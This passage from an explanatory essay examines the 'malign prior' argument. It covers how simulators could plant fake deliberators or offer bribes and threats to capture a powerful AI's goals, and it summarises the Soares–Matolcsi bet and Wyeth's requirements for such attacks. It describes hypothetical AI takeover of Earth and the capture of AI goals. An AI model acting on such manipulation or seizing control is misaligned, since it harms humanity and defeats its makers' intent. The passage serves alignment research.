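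He compared the task to describing a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has long since spread out. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of the gas today, but it is far harder to describe only arrangements that would gather in the corner again if time ran backward. Similarly, survivors can easily invent doomed civilizations, but physics never produced most of the ones they would invent.

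Matolcsi replied that the AI lacks the same information. Suppose half of all civilizations succeed in controlling their AI, and each of these later runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Out of every 100 civilizations, 50 lose control of a real AI and the other 50 run 100 simulations in total. An AI that knows only this should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is simulated. It then learns that its planet has a certain gravity and that its makers have two eyes. These facts may be rare among real civilizations, but they don't change the odds if the AI can't tell whether they are rarer there than in simulations. The simulators therefore only need to simulate AIs that could plausibly be real, without identifying the actual one.

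The two agreed to bet $100 and let a panel of judges decide the winner. While they were drafting the terms, Soares conceded that his argument about missing information was wrong. The simulators could watch their own part of the universe for an alien civilization about to launch a hostile AI, and use that as their sample instead of inventing one. Even a much vaguer guess would be enough if the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs did not differ from real ones in some predictable way.

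Soares's remaining reservation, which another commenter had pressed, was that a superintelligence would be hard to fool. An ideal reasoner could work out which environments simulators ever create, and if its own was not among them, it would know that it was not simulated. Matolcsi's plan allows for this by targeting young AIs. To earn the reward, an AI must bind itself to leave humanity alone before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is simulated.

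The concession matters for planted deliberators because an outside agent doesn't need to know whose brain the makers recorded. It can simulate many plausible Earths, each with its own recorded person, and design all of those people to want paperclips. The AI on Earth then has to estimate how often a file like its own comes from such a simulation, and the file's details don't help it do so. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* pointed out that a later civilization in our own universe might even have records of what people fed into their AI, and would then lack very little information.

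The reservation about superintelligence suggests a partial defence. The makers could have the AI delay every irreversible step until it is intelligent enough to judge whether it is simulated. If the AI instead identified its deliberators once, soon after it started, it would do so when it was easiest to fool.

An agent's lack of information about a deliberator does more to protect her from threats. Take the agent that threatens harm worth 5 percent of the future's value unless she concedes 1 percent. If it lacks 10 bits about her, it can respond only to the average behavior of about 1,000 possible deliberators. Her own refusal then adds about 0.005 percent to the expected harm, far less than the 1 percent she would give up by conceding. But this assumes she decides independently of the others. If all 1,000 reason the same way and she is updateless, her policy is also theirs, and refusing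 again risks the full 5 percent.

### Buying a planet and buying a goal

Whether an outside agent has enough resources for an attack also depends on what it asks for. Matolcsi asks an AI to give up one planet, and perhaps some time. He estimates that an AI that delayed colonizing space by a year would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, so simulators could compensate it with relatively little. Capturing a deliberation-based goal, by contrast, means taking everything the AI will ever control. Soares had argued that nobody can buy half a universe by offering less than half of one, and by the same logic an honest bribe for the whole goal would have to be very large.

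A planted deliberator costs much less than a bribe, because the agent pays nobody and needs only enough computing power to simulate the AI's early life convincingly. The prices in the debate are therefore a reason to doubt that an agent could afford bribes, but almost no reason to doubt that it could afford planted simulations.

Soares also expected competition. Many distant agents might bid for the same AI, and most of them would have no interest in human welfare. Rival bids mean that an agent trading honestly has to offer the AI more, but they don't help the real deliberators. If the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its goal comes from someone who wants paperclips, a 39.9 percent chance that it comes from someone who wants staples, and a 0.1 percent chance that it comes from the woman its makers recorded, her forests lose out whether the AI ends up making paperclips or staples.

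One commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that an AI that had taken over the universe could also run many simulations of its own early life, without offering any reward for sparing humanity. A young AI would then expect to be in one of those simulations and would ignore the ones that do offer a reward. Matolcsi answered that the reward takes up most of the resources, and that an AI which wants as many planets as possible would not offer more than people who are desperate to save the Earth.

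The makers of an AI with a deliberation-based target might use the same tactic. Once the AI was secure, it could run many faithful simulations of its early life in which the brain data came from the real woman. If the young AI expected this, it would give her more weight. Neither side would be offering rewards, so Matolcsi's answer would not apply. The outcome would depend on computing power and on how easily a short program could find each side's simulations, and an agent with a larger or simpler universe would have the advantage. The AI would also have to identify the right woman before it could run faithful simulations of her.

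### What the simulators' world must be like

Wyeth began to take the malign prior argument more seriously in 2025, after conversations at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Several researchers, including Demski and Kosoy, had tried to persuade him, and he credits Sam Eisenstat with finally succeeding. He gave up his view that the universal prior was sound because it does not assume that the predictor is a physical part of the world.

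A predictor that uses the prior would therefore assign a low probability to running inside a robot. Simulators who care only about decision makers would explain why it is there, which gives their hypothesis an undeserved advantage. Wyeth adds that he could have reached this view sooner by thinking like a security engineer, who expects that someone can exploit a false assumption in a system even before anyone has worked out how.

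He then listed the conditions the simulators' world would have to meet for the attack to succeed. The last column shows how each condition applies to a target defined by deliberation.

| Requirement | Why it is difficult | Does it protect a deliberation? |
|---|---|---|
| Its laws are simple. | Each extra bit halves its weight. | Yes, against planted simulations. A deliberator can also find threats in complicated worlds. |
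| Intelligent life evolves there by itself. | A program that had to spell out what intelligence is could point to the real AI more briefly. | Yes, against planted simulations. |
| Life evolves early. | It takes many bits to point to a very late moment. | Yes, against planted simulations. A deliberator has time to study late eras. |
| Its inhabitants want to influence other worlds. | Wyeth suspects that wanting this is a philosophical mistake. | Less than usual, because the prize is so large. |
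| They have a lot of computing power. | They must simulate many decision makers. | Somewhat, though one success could be enough. |
| They can coordinate with rival simulators. | None of them can compute the universal prior, so they may struggle to predict one another. | Not much, since the real deliberators can lose to any of them. |

The target's world should also be computable and preferably simple, because otherwise the simulators would need far more simulations to include it. Someone in that world must be able to reason about the simulators, at least roughly. A deliberation-based target makes this condition easy to meet, since the deliberator may spend centuries studying other worlds and the AI has to predict what she finds.

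If the six requirements were independent and each held in half of the worlds that would otherwise qualify, one world in 64 would meet them all, which is a 6-bit penalty for the simulators. If each held in one world in a thousand, the penalty would be about 60 bits. Wyeth does not estimate these probabilities. He thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that even simulators who met every condition would not have a drastic advantage over the honest hypothesis.

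### Why simulators would bother

The critic from 2024 also doubted that outsiders would have a motive to attack. The critic argued that if everyone lives inside some program and is trying to work out which one, simulators and their victims are in the same position. A civilization that deceives others is spending resources to make it more likely that someone is deceiving it. If it expects others to reason as it does, it should leave them alone. One participant replied that some reasoners will be more naive than others, so a careful civilization can deceive the naive ones without becoming a victim itself. The two eventually agreed that sophisticated agents might all leave the prior alone, which would make the prior safe to trust.

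This truce would be fragile when a deliberation defines an AI's goals. Christiano expected civilizations to influence a few important decisions, and few decisions would matter more than a single deliberation that settles what a powerful AI does forever. Simulators can also choose whom to target. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that people who try to extract a safe AI design directly from a prior may be showing that they are not very careful, which would make them attractive targets.

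The simulators must also remain willing to run the simulations after they have succeeded at home. When Matolcsi said he would commit to running his, a commenter asked why his future self should care, since a child can swear to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and the adult will ignore him. Matolcsi thought the adult would probably keep the promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. The commenter replied that such a fraction might matter more to people who had a good use for every star.

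An outside agent has the same problem, because it will never get news of the AI on Earth, whatever it does. The deliberator can take advantage of this by using her unlimited computer to simulate the agent's later history and see whether it carries out its promises or threats. If it loses interest, she can ignore it. The AI on Earth has no such computer and would have to guess.

### From the ideal prior to a working AI

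Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. Simulators lose weight as important moments pass without interference, although a planted deliberator can avoid that loss because she never has to disturb anything the AI observes. Nobody can build a robot that runs the universal prior, so a real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply.

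The comments on his post show how much depends on the approximation. One commenter noted that a version with a fixed limit on running time would usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes too much computation. The method would then rely on some shorter program that happened to predict well, perhaps one with goals of its own. Another commenter expected early superintelligent AIs to reason with rough common sense, as people do, and to adopt a formal theory only after thinking of all these problems themselves.

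Common sense might not be enough, since *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes its argument without the universal prior. Little new work on the question has appeared since. At the end of March 2026, the newest post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, was Wyeth's from April 2025.

An AI that starts with a bad prior can correct its beliefs but may be unable to correct its goal, because some deliberation-based definitions of the goal themselves favor short programs. QACI weights possible worlds and locations by their simplicity, and a definition like Christiano's from 2012 may need a similar rule to choose among models of a person's brain. The AI might become certain that it lives on the real Earth and that the woman in the next room is the one its makers recorded. But if the formula gives more weight to a woman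 whom outsiders planted in a simpler universe, the AI will still serve the planted woman, and it will calculate her weight more accurately as it becomes more intelligent.
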